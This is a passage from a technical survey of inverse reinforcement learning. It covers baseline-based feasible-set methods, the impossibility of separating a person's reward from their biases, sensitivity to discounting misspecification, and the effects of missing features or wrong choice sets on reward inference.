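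Their feasible-set method avoids this because a poor demonstrator only adds a weak constraint. Let $d_k(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that person $k$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, so that the return is proportional to $r\cdot d_k$. The person's shortfall must not exceed a limit $\epsilon_k$. Comparing the person with every possible policy would be cumbersome, so the method introduces an unknown value $v(s)$ for each state and requires

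$$(1-\gamma)\,\mu_0\cdot v - r\cdot d_k \le \epsilon_k, \qquad v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\big]$$

where $\mu_0$ gives the probability of starting in each state. The second inequality makes $v$ at least as large as the best achievable return from each state, and the first then limits the shortfall. All the demonstrators share the same $v$, so each new person adds exactly one linear inequality. Someone with a limit of 1, the largest possible shortfall on this scale, rules out nothing and can't outvote anybody.

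A constant reward still meets these constraints, because the shares of time always add up to one, so $r\cdot d$ is the same for every way of behaving.

One remedy is a coverage penalty, which requires the second inequality to hold by a margin of at least $\delta$ for every state-action pair that nobody has tried. Kim and colleagues prove that a policy which spends a share $m$ of its time on untried pairs then falls short of the best return by at least $\delta m$ minus the smallest of the limits $\epsilon_k$. This excludes a constant reward only if $\delta m$ is larger than that limit for some policy. If $\delta$ is no larger than the smallest limit, a constant reward always remains feasible, because raising $v$ by the same amount in every state creates the required margin. The penalty therefore works best when at least one demonstrator is known to be nearly optimal, but the method was meant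 to avoid that assumption.

The other remedy is to compare the demonstrators with a policy known to be much worse, such as random behaviour. Among the rewards that satisfy all the constraints, the learner picks the one that maximises

$$r\cdot(\bar d - d_{\text{base}})$$

where $\bar d$ is the demonstrators' average behaviour and $d_{\text{base}}$ is the baseline's. A constant reward scores zero, so it loses to any feasible reward that favours the demonstrators.

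This rule also favors narrow hypotheses. The rewards must add up to one, so each route that a hypothesis $h$ accepts gets a reward of $1/|h|$, the same quantity as in the size principle. That is 1/12 for each of the twelve routes under "anything goes", 1/6 for each of the six under "off the rug", and 1/3 for each of the three under the narrowest hypothesis. If the baseline picks routes at random, it earns an average of 1/12 under all three hypotheses. The mug-carrier, who keeps to the three routes the narrowest one accepts, beats it by 0, 1/12 and 1/4 respectively.

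The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline already stays off the rug and picks among those six routes at random, "off the rug" scores zero, just like a constant reward, because the baseline already follows that rule. If people can say that one demonstrator is better than another by at least some amount, their judgment adds another linear constraint, which excludes constant rewards without a baseline.

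Kim and colleagues tested the baseline method in a grid of 400 positions with 20 portals, which served as shortcuts when used correctly. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The researchers measured how far the ideal behaviour fell short of the best return under the learned reward, with zero being perfect. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to twenty, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with the baseline method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy. The baseline method had learned to use all twenty portals from demonstrators who each knew only one. The comparison somewhat favours the baseline method, because the maximum-entropy learner assumed the same fixed noise level for everyone and the test did not include methods that estimate each demonstrator's skill.

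### Demonstrations for language models

A language model's task fits the same framework. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and a demonstration is an answer that someone has written. Training a model to reproduce such answers is behavioural cloning. Developers then usually learn a reward from people's comparisons between answers, which is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. IRL would instead infer the reward from the written answers.

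Two features of language make the ambiguity worse. The demonstrations cover a tiny fraction of all possible texts, so they barely constrain the rewards for the rest. A maximum-entropy learner also can't compute $Z(w)$ by summing $e^{\,w\cdot f}$ over every possible answer. Szot and colleagues explain that in large problems such methods estimate this sum from samples of the current policy's behaviour, so the learned reward depends on which alternatives the policy produces. On the other hand, the result of every action is known in advance, because adding a token to a text has only one possible result. The model before fine-tuning also provides a natural baseline policy.

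Kim and colleagues (2026) tested their method on arithmetic problems that a model solves by calling tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. They built five artificial demonstrators, each of which used one tool correctly and wrote "unknown" in place of the other four. On problems that needed several tools, none gave a fully correct answer. The baseline wrote "unknown" every time. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, to score answers, and checked how often it preferred the correct answer to one with a single wrong tool name.

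The model preferred the correct answer 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. A maximum-entropy learner averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the learner fitting the combined data of five people who were mostly wrong. The experiment supports the claim that a learner can combine partial skills into a reward that none of the demonstrators satisfies. But a reward that ranks the wrong answer first in a quarter of these pairs is a weak guide, and the test did not include training a model on it.

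## When the demonstrator's rationality is unknown

All the methods so far start from a model of behaviour chosen in advance, usually one in which mistakes are random. But people also make systematic mistakes and act on false beliefs. In an essay on learners that have the wrong model of a person, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who walks to a café that has already closed. If the learner assumes the person knew it was closed, it will infer that they wanted a walk rather than a drink. Likewise, someone who keeps forgetting a password may appear to want to reset it.

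Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate a person's reward function from their mistakes, and that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help. This is a problem for the obvious remedy of inferring both together.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person by two unknowns. One is the reward function $R$. The other is a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all of the person's skill, biases and errors. Perfect optimality and Boltzmann rationality are both planners. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the person's policy $\pi$ if

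$$p(R) = \pi$$

In the easiest case, the learner knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every state. It can already predict every action, so it would gain nothing from watching longer.

Even so, every reward function fits every policy, because for any $R$ we can choose a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. For example, the mug-carrier's careful trips around the table are consistent with wanting to pour coffee into the laptop, if we assume the person is bad enough at getting what they want.

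A robot that doesn't know which reward function is right also can't choose a policy that is safe under all of them. A policy's regret is how far its return falls short of the best possible return. Whatever policy the robot follows, there is some reward function under which that policy has at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Mindermann and Armstrong take this result from Everitt and colleagues (2017), who studied agents that see a corrupted version of their reward.

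Let $R$ be the reward function with the largest gap, $M$, between the best and worst policies. Suppose the robot's policy falls short of the best by $x$ under $R$. If the true reward is $-R$, the worst policy becomes the best, and the robot falls short by $M - x$. Either $x$ or $M - x$ must be at least $M/2$. Since the learner can't rule out either reward, it can't guarantee a shortfall smaller than $M/2$.

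This is a worst-case claim. A learner with reason to think $R$ more likely than $-R$ could do better on average. When many hypotheses fit the data, the usual reason to favor some is that they are simpler.

### Why simplicity does not help

Mindermann and Armstrong construct three pairs that fit any policy but tell us nothing useful about the person. They call them degenerate.

The first combines the zero reward with an indifferent planner, which follows $\pi$ regardless of the reward. The second uses a reward $R_\pi$ that gives 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for anything else. Its greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The third negates both parts of the second, so the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

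Negation works for sensible pairs too. If $(p, R)$ fits, so does $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward function as if it had the opposite sign. For the mug-carrier, this gives at least five explanations of the same trips:

| Planner | Reward | The person's mistakes | What a robot maximising the reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward | Zero everywhere | None | Anything |
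| Greedy | 1 for what the person does | None | Copy the person |
| Greedy, reversed | −1 for what the person does | Every step | Anything the person would not do |
| Usually picks better actions | Reach the desk, avoid the rug and laptop | Occasional | Carry the mug safely |
| Usually picks worse actions | The same reward, negated | Nearly constant | Stay away from the desk, and seek out the rug and laptop |

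Mindermann and Armstrong compare how simple these are using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Suppose the shortest program for the mug-carrier's policy takes 10,000 bits. Adding the instruction "apply the planner to the reward" to a program for any compatible pair gives a program for the policy. If this instruction takes 20 bits, no compatible pair can have a program shorter than 9,980 bits, because otherwise the policy would have a program shorter than 10,000 bits.

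The first degenerate pair consists of the program for the policy, plus the instructions "ignore the reward" and "the reward is zero". If these instructions take another 20 bits, the pair takes 10,020 bits, which is within 40 bits of the shortest pair. The other two pairs also need only the policy and a few short instructions. The simplest hypotheses therefore include both the broadest one, that the person wants nothing in particular, and a reward given only for exact imitation, which is about as narrow as a reward can be.

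The size principle doesn't help here either. It favored the narrow hypothesis, "off the rug and clear of the laptop", over the zero reward because a Boltzmann-rational planner with zero reward is equally likely to take any of the twelve routes. If the planner may instead keep to the three demonstrated routes regardless of the reward, each trip has a probability of 1/3 under both hypotheses, and the narrow one loses the 64-to-1 advantage it had after three trips.

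Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that any pair people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. One argument is that a reasonable pair has to specify exactly how the person goes wrong. In experiments on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to include such details. If a reasonable pair took 10,500 bits, and each extra bit halved a hypothesis's initial probability, the pair would start out $2^{480}$ times less likely than the zero reward with its indifferent planner.

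The conjecture may be false. A person's real goals and habits of thought generate their behaviour, so a description of them might be the shortest program for the policy. Mindermann and Armstrong also cite as evidence that thousands of years of thinking about rationality have produced no simple method for finding the true pair, but this shows only that such a method is hard to find. Their main result doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the true pair were the simplest, the degenerate pairs would be almost as simple, so a preference for simplicity would barely distinguish between them.

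### What the argument assumes

The length of a program depends on the programming language. An invented language could give the true pair the one-character name "0" and require millions of characters for every other pair. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations have short programs, such as attaching a zero reward to a planner or negating both parts of a pair. This requirement is modest, since picking the action with the highest reward takes only a short loop in most languages. A language with a word for "maximise" but none for "minimise" might still make the sensible pair a few bits shorter than its negation, but that difference would not be evidence about the person.

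The argument also assumes that the policy is the only evidence. If speaking counts as an action, the policy includes everything the person would say about their wishes, and for any reward, some planner would produce those words. The policy doesn't include evidence about how the brain produces the behaviour, because different mechanisms can produce the same policy. A brain scan might show that the mug-carrier compares routes before choosing one, which an indifferent planner wouldn't need to do. But someone would still have to decide which part of the mechanism counts as what the person wants.

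Mindermann and Armstrong consider one proposal of this kind, which treats human biases as the best use of limited brainpower in the environments where people evolved. They object that this would be extremely difficult in practice and that it wrongly assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution.

They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as nearly rational behaviour, and that it can't derive these from observation. They compare this to David Hume's point that no description of how things are can tell us how they ought to be without a further premise. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and they often agree. If the argument is right, people must share assumptions that they did not learn by observing behaviour.

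It is unclear how strong the assumptions need to be. Suppose we require a planner, given any reward function, to take actions with better long-term results more often than worse ones. The indifferent planner fails this test because under many rewards it would keep doing the wrong thing. The greedy planner fails because it ignores long-term results, and the reversed planners fail too. So this one assumption excludes all three degenerate pairs and the negation of the sensible pair.

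It doesn't exclude the reward for imitation, though, since that reward also fits a perfectly optimal planner. Rawat and Rust give a version that fits the economists' standard behaviour model. If each action's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, the expected future value is zero in every state, so choices depend only on immediate rewards and the model reproduces the person's behaviour exactly. To exclude this reward, we need an assumption about rewards rather than planners, for example that rewards depend only on a few features such as the rug and the laptop.

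### Learning a person's biases

Giving the learner a short list of possible biases is one way to make weaker assumptions than Boltzmann rationality. Steinhardt and Evans describe a simulation in which Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing it is tedious, with a penalty of 1, and finishing it brings an unknown reward. Finishing early is slightly better, so a perfectly rational person would write the paper on the first day or never, but Alice waits until the last day.

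After six days, a learner that assumed noisy rationality had become very confident that Alice did not care about the paper. When she finally wrote it, the learner explained the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate of the reward returned to roughly where it had started. A second learner, which also considered hyperbolic discounting (giving extra weight to the immediate present), never became confident that Alice didn't care. It could learn from her delay because it considered only two kinds of planner. If it had considered every possible planner, it would have faced the degenerate pairs again.

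Chan and colleagues (2021) found that a learner can sometimes infer the reward better from an irrational demonstrator than from a perfect expert, if it knows what kind of irrationality the demonstrator has. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) cite this finding in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations of several similar tasks. Mindermann and Armstrong describe two assumptions behind an early version of this work. One was that the person's planner is close to noisy rationality, so the learner starts there and adjusts the planner to fit the behaviour. The other was that the learner can first study the planner on tasks where it knows the reward. For example, we could ask the mug-carrier to walk around a chalk line. If they regularly cut the corner by ten centimetres, the learner can treat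 a footprint on the corner of the rug as the same mistake. This works only if the person really tries to avoid the line and makes the same mistakes in both tasks. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's group found it difficult to learn biases without prior knowledge. The impossibility argument gives us reason to expect this, since without such assumptions the planner the learner finds need not resemble the real one.

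A demonstrator who is still learning provides another kind of evidence. Suppose the mug-carrier crosses the rug often in the first week and hardly ever by the fourth. If practice brings people closer to what they want, the change suggests that the mug-carrier dislikes crossing the rug, even if they still make many mistakes. But the negated pair, in which the mug-carrier wants to walk on the rug and gets steadily worse at it, also fits the whole month. To reject that pair, the learner has to assume that practice usually helps, which is another normative assumption, though few people would dispute it.

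The objection to ambitious value learning, that there may be no consistent set of values to find, applies here too. Mindermann and Armstrong cite studies in which people's judgements of their own values changed with the order of the questions. In another study, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Americans and Indians also explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Any split into planner and reward therefore depends partly on who makes it and how they are asked.

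If values are partly constructed in this way, a normative assumption helps settle what the person's values are taken to be, as well as helping the learner find hidden facts about them. Some pairs are still better than others. The mug-carrier might rate a clean rug above a short walk in one conversation and below it in another, but would probably never say that they wanted coffee in the laptop. The learner could then aim for the range of rewards the person might accept, instead of a single one.

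### Separating preferences from beliefs

The person carrying the mug may avoid the rug to keep it clean or because they believe it is slippery, and their trips look the same either way. If the rug is actually safe and the person doesn't mind dirt on it, a robot could take the shorter route across.

Rawat and Rust explain that economists have long known about this problem. A person's behaviour depends on their reward function, their discount factor and their beliefs about where each action leads. Without further restrictions, behaviour doesn't determine all three. In a room with 100 positions and four actions at each, the choice probabilities provide 300 independent numbers. By Rawat and Rust's count, the unknowns are one discount factor, 300 rewards and 40,000 beliefs, one for each combination of a position, an action and a next position.

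Economists usually deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. The learner can then estimate those probabilities from data and concentrate on the reward. With some restrictions on the rewards, it can also determine the discount factor. But the assumption of rational expectations fails for the person outside the closed café.

The opposite approach is to assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Anderson and colleagues (2025) did this for professional tennis players, assuming that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. Assuming the reward is reasonable in professional tennis, where everyone knows the players' goals, but in ordinary life people's goals are usually what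 we want to find out.

### When the behaviour model is slightly wrong

In practice, a designer will choose a behaviour model that is roughly right. How useful this is depends on whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. In their general study of misspecification, Skalse and Abate suppose that the person's behaviour comes from a process $g$, while the learner assumes a model $f$. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward function $R_H$ that satisfies

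$$f(R_H) = g(R^*)$$

where $R^*$ is the true reward. The model tolerates the error if every such $R_H$ is good enough for the intended use.

Perfect optimality allows for no errors. Boltzmann rationality allows for some, and a learner that assumes it will still identify the best behaviour if the demonstrator takes every action some of the time and the best actions most often. Suppose the mug-carrier takes a clear route on 60 per cent of trips, crosses the rug on 30 per cent because they misjudge where it begins, and passes the laptop on 10 per cent. If the clear routes are best, the learner will infer this correctly. But it may wrongly conclude that the person would rather cross the rug than pass the laptop, and a robot will act on this mistake if something blocks the clear routes.

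If we need the correct order of all policies, a Boltzmann-rational model can be wrong only about the value of $\beta$, which changes the scale of the rewards. Likewise, a causal entropy maximisation model can be wrong only about how much the person likes randomness.

None of the three models is robust to errors in the discount factor. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, on which two rewards are close only if using one in place of the other never leads to much worse results. They prove that, in any environment where actions make a difference, any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a distance of at least about 0.5, which they consider very large. The same is true of errors about where actions lead.

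Potential shaping shows how this can happen. The walk from door to hall to desk ends with a reward of 1 at the desk. If the hall has a potential of 100 and the discount factor is 0.9, the step into the hall earns 90 and the step to the desk earns −99. The walk is then worth $90 - 0.9 \times 99 = 0.9$, the same as without shaping. With the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.91, the walk is worth $90 - 0.91 \times 99 = -0.09$, so standing at the door forever and earning zero is better.

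If the person's real discount factor is 0.91 but the learner assumes 0.9, the learner may return a reward that keeps a robot using 0.91 at the door forever. A robot using 0.9 would still walk to the desk, because the learner fitted the reward to that behaviour. A learner's preference for small rewards would also make a potential of 100 unlikely. But Skalse and Abate find that most of their analysis holds even when they add assumptions about which rewards a learner is likely to return.

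People may not have a constant discount factor in the first place. Psychological experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward $t$ steps away the weight $1/(1+kt)$, describes people better. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate it with a gym membership that costs 1. Exercising then costs 16, and its benefits are worth 30 one step later. With $k = 1$, the whole plan is worth

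$$-1 - \tfrac{16}{2} + \tfrac{30}{3} = 1$$

at the start, so it beats going home, which is worth 0. After buying the membership, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, and going home is now better.

The person's behavior depends on how they handle this reversal. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naïve one buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated one foresees the problem and never buys it. A learner observing the naïve person and assuming perfect optimality with ordinary discounting must infer that they enjoy buying memberships, or at least don't mind the cost.

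The problem remains even if the learner knows how the person discounts. Skalse and Abate prove that for nearly any environment with a limited number of steps, and for any true reward, another reward produces the same hyperbolic behaviour but has different optimal policies under ordinary discounting. The only exception is when both kinds of discounting give the next step the same weight, and even then the problem occurs in some environments. So a learner can't rely on behaviour alone to work out what such a person would do if they stopped changing their mind.

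Hong and colleagues are more optimistic, though they too begin with a negative result. For tasks with a continuous range of actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner's model predicts but whose reward is very different from the one the learner infers. The construction makes the exact recorded actions far more likely under one particular reward, but within a range of actions so narrow that overall behaviour hardly changes. They consider this unlikely in practice, since a real person's biases don't depend on which actions someone happened to record.

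They then prove that the average error is limited under two assumptions. One is that a single reward fits the data best. The other, called strong log-concavity, roughly means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. If $\theta^*$ stands for the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

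The right-hand side contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour $\pi^*$ and the model's prediction $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant $c$ measures how sharply the probabilities of actions respond to the reward. Halving the divergence halves the upper bound on the squared error in the reward.

Hong and colleagues also give an upper bound on the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. The bound shrinks in proportion to the error in the discount factor, but it can be too loose to be useful. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, the bound is about 8.9. By comparison, someone who always takes the same action diverges by only 1.4 from a model that picks among the four at random.

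The errors in their experiments were much smaller. In simulated grids, the demonstrators overestimated their control over events or cared too little about the future. In a game about landing a spacecraft, some demonstrators had not finished learning to play. In each case, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the model of the demonstrator. The researchers also recorded ten people playing the game. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of the reward improved as the researchers made its model more like these players.

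These tests are encouraging but fairly easy. The learner had to find only one number, such as the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. In the test with real players, the researchers improved the model by mixing in more and more of a policy copied from those same players, so the model was bound to approach the right answer. A designer who doesn't already have an accurate model can't improve it this way.

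The two sets of theorems are compatible, partly because they make different assumptions about ambiguity. Hong and colleagues assume that one reward fits best, which excludes potential shaping. For example, if the only unknown is the value of the desk, no learner can return a reward with a potential of 100 in the hall. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including shaped ones, and shaping makes small errors in the discount factor so harmful.

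Hong and colleagues also measure errors in the reward differently from Skalse and Abate. Suppose one reward gives 0.001 for staying off the rug and −0.001 for crossing it, and another reverses the signs. With $\beta = 1$ and one route of each kind, a person with the first reward stays off the rug on 50.05 per cent of trips, and a person with the second on 49.95 per cent. A tiny error in the model could therefore lead us to infer the wrong reward. Hong and colleagues would count the resulting error in the reward as tiny too, because the two rewards are numerically so close. Skalse and Abate would count it as the largest possible, because a robot that maximised the wrong reward would always take the wrong route. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof about small changes in behaviour depends on rewards very close to zero, which they think few people have.

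The optimistic result applies best when the reward has a few well-chosen parameters and the person clearly cares about the outcome. Even then, a model that predicts behaviour well can be badly wrong about the reward if the constant $c$ is small. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly, and may do better than a model that has the right goal but is slightly wrong about how the person pursues it.

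Steinhardt and Evans grant that the way someone does a boring task usually shows what it is for, so the better explanation should also predict the details better. But they point out that in the history of language modelling, simple models that ignored grammar predicted text better than models built on it. They suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward and concentrating on getting those right. For the mug-carrier, predicting every step of an ordinary trip would matter less than predicting what they do when the only short way to the desk leads across the rug.

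## Which features a reward may refer to

A learner can't infer that someone wants to protect the laptop if its reward functions can't refer to the laptop. All the methods so far assume some vocabulary for describing the room, such as a designer's list of features or the raw positions of objects. A learner with a faulty vocabulary can infer the wrong reward even if its model of the person's behaviour is right.

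The learner's representation may contain irrelevant features that happen to match the demonstrations, such as whether a route is in the sun. It may lack a feature that matters, such as the distance to a sleeping cat. Or it may divide up the room differently from the person, for example by including a gap between the table and a chair where the person sees a single obstacle.

### Irrelevant features that match by accident

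Suppose the three routes that avoid both the rug and the laptop are also the only ones in the sun. "Stay in the sun" then accepts the same three routes as "stay off the rug and clear of the laptop". Both hypotheses fit every trip, and the size principle can't separate them because they are equally narrow. But if someone moves the laptop into the sun, a robot that has learned to stay in the sun will carry coffee past it.

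*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a spoken or written instruction to tell the learner what matters. In its task, a robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe each state: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for its orientation, and seven for the locations of the person, the laptop and the table. A neural network that learns a reward from all nineteen can easily find accidental patterns in a few demonstrations.

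The method first asks a language model, GPT-4o, which of the numbers the instruction concerns. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct answer marks the positions of the hand and the laptop as relevant and everything else as irrelevant. This list of ones and zeros is called a mask. The reward network then trains on the demonstrations with the usual maximum-entropy objective, plus a penalty for depending on anything irrelevant:

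$$\lambda \sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}\mid \ell)-r(s\mid \ell)\,\big|$$

Here $\ell$ is the instruction, $m_j$ is 1 if the $j$th number is relevant and 0 if not, and $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ after adding a random amount between 0 and 1 to that number. If a reward function gives 2 points per unit of sunlight and the mask marks sunlight as irrelevant, the random change alters the reward by 1 on average, so the penalty is $\lambda$ for each state. A reward function that ignores sunlight has no such penalty.

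Real instructions are often vague. If the person says only "Stay away", a second language model, GPT-5, compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the shortest path passes close to the laptop and the demonstration curves around it, the model can complete the instruction as "Stay away from the laptop". When several completions are plausible, it returns all of them, and each becomes a training example. Like the method of Chou and colleagues, this comparison relies on detours, so it can't help if the person's preferred route is also the shortest.

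Hwang and colleagues tested the method on simulated people who cared about up to five things, such as the mug's angle and its distance from the laptop. Each person could want more or less of each thing, or not care about it, which gives 242 possible preferences. They measured how often the learned reward was higher for the better of two new trajectories. Their method did up to 15 per cent better than an earlier one that gave the network the instruction but no mask. The earlier method needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

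Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero, instead of penalising their use, worked well with perfect masks but badly with the language model's masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. If the mask wrongly removes the laptop's position, the reward cannot depend on it, however many demonstrations there are. With the penalty, the reward can still depend on the laptop's position if the better fit to the demonstrations outweighs the penalty.

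The masks were often wrong. In a test with vague instructions about one object at a time, only 53 per cent of the numbers that the language model marked as relevant were relevant. This rose to 71 per cent when the model completed the instructions before marking the numbers, compared with 79 per cent for instructions that were clear from the start. The share of relevant numbers that it found fell from 91 to 88 per cent. The model found a correct completion 76 per cent of the time on average over five rounds, but the researchers trained the reward networks on the most accurate round, so the later results look somewhat better than a typical user could expect.

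Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences on a real robot arm. With masking, the gap in quality between the trajectories that the learned rewards ranked highest and the best available ones was 45 per cent smaller than with the unmasked method. With perfect masks, it was 59 per cent smaller.

Masking can also make a hypothesis too broad, because it treats whatever the instruction leaves out as irrelevant. Suppose the person says "Keep it off the rug" and assumes that avoiding the laptop is too obvious to mention. A correct mask for this instruction excludes the laptop, so the penalty pushes the learner towards a reward that ignores the laptop, even if every demonstration avoids it. People tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, so the language model would have to guess what they take for granted as well as interpret what they say.

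The same problem affects rewards learned from comparisons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who always prefers a large red box to a small blue one. A learner that uses only colour makes no errors in training, but then wrongly chooses a small red box over a large blue one. The proposed method asks the person for a reason, such as "because it picks up the large box", represents it as a direction in feature space, and trains the reward so that differences along this direction explain the preference. This made the learned reward up to 1.5 times as accurate when accidental patterns from training changed. According to *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), reward models for language models have similar trouble with the length and style of answers.

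### When the feature that matters is missing

Suppose a cat is sleeping in the room and the person carrying the mug keeps well away from it. The learner has features for the rug and the laptop but none for the cat, so it will fit a reward to the person's detours using the features it has.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm carrying a cup. A person pushes the arm away because it is too close to them. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, but the push also moves the arm slightly closer to the table, so the robot infers that the person wants the cup carried low.

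Keeping several hypotheses doesn't prevent this, because Bayesian updating only compares them with one another and doesn't test whether any of them is good. Suppose a learner initially considers two hypotheses equally likely, and a trip has a probability of 0.5 under the first and 0.05 under the second. After seeing the trip, the learner becomes 91 per cent sure of the first. It becomes just as sure if the probabilities are 0.0005 and 0.00005, although neither hypothesis then explains the trip well.

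Bobu and colleagues propose that the robot should infer $\beta$ as well, instead of assuming a fixed value. If the right reward function is among the hypotheses, the person will look fairly competent under it, and a high $\beta$ will fit. Otherwise, the person will look erratic under every hypothesis, and only low values will fit.

Suppose the mug-carrier makes twelve trips and crosses the rug on eight of them because of where the cat sleeps. One hypothesis, "likes the rug", assigns a reward of 2 to each of the six rug routes and 0 to the others, and its rival swaps these values. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, the trips favour "likes the rug" by $e^8$, or about 3,000 to 1. But at that $\beta$, someone who liked the rug this much would cross it on about 88 per cent of trips, and the mug-carrier crossed it on only 67 per cent. The best-fitting $\beta$ is about 0.35, which reduces the odds to 16 to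 1. The learner still favours the wrong hypothesis, but with much less confidence, and the low $\beta$ is a sign that both hypotheses may be missing a relevant feature.

This works only if the designer fixes the size of the weights, since demonstrations can't separate that size from $\beta$. Fixing the size also excludes the zero reward. At $\beta = 0$, every hypothesis predicts that the person picks routes at random, which is what the zero reward predicts at any $\beta$. Trips that look random could therefore mean that the person doesn't care which route they take, or that they care about something the learner has no feature for. A learner that includes the zero reward may conclude that any route is acceptable, while one that excludes it can treat the low $\beta$ as a sign that a feature is missing. The second conclusion is safer, but the demonstrations don't show that it is correct.

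*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to demonstrations. The robot arm had features for efficiency, closeness to a table and closeness to a laptop. After a flawless simulated demonstration of keeping a cup close to the table, the robot became confident of the right weights with the highest available $\beta$. It also inferred the right weights from a real person's demonstration of the same behaviour, but with a lower $\beta$. When the demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, for which the robot had no feature, its belief spread almost evenly over all the weights at the lowest values of $\beta$. A robot could stop and ask for help when the most likely $\beta$ falls below some threshold under every hypothesis.

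For pushes, the robot has to react immediately and has no time for the full calculation. The 2018 method compares the push $u$ with $u^*$, the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\big(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\big)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of directions in which the person can push. Suppose there are two, down and sideways, and only the downward part affects a known feature. A push of 3 down and 4 sideways has a squared effort of 25, while a push of 3 straight down has a squared effort of 9, so $\hat\beta$ is about 0.06. If the sideways part is only 0.5, $\hat\beta$ is 4. In the first case the person put most of their effort into something the robot has no feature for, so the robot should learn little from the push.

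In a 2018 study, twelve people corrected a robot arm as it carried a cup. When their corrections concerned a feature the robot lacked, the robot ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour with this method than when it learned equally from every push. When the robot had the relevant feature, the two methods performed about the same. The method reduces the harm from a missing feature but doesn't supply the feature.

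A low $\beta$ can also mean that the person is clumsy. And a high $\beta$ doesn't prove that the features are complete, because the known ones may explain the behaviour by coincidence. If the cat always sleeps on the rug, someone who avoids the cat will seem to be reliably avoiding the rug. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that such coincidences become more likely as the set of hypotheses grows, because a large set usually contains something that fits. The learner then needs many more demonstrations to rule out every hypothesis.

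### Alternatives the person did not have

A demonstration is informative only when compared with what the person could have done instead. These alternatives are called the choice set, and a learner can be wrong about them even if its features are perfect. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

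A learner that is wrong about which options were available will misjudge how broad each hypothesis is. Suppose a ladder blocks all six routes across the rug, but the learner's map doesn't show it. The person doesn't mind the rug and makes three trips along the six remaining routes. The learner counts twelve possible routes under "anything goes" and six under "off the rug", so after three trips it favours "off the rug" by 8 to 1. In fact, the person had the same six routes under both hypotheses, so the trips are not evidence for either one.

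The opposite mistake keeps the learner from ruling out broad hypotheses. If the learner wrongly thinks that only the three demonstrated routes were open, each trip has a probability of 1/3 under "anything goes", "off the rug" and "off the rug and clear of the laptop". Seeing more trips therefore doesn't change the relative probabilities of the three hypotheses.

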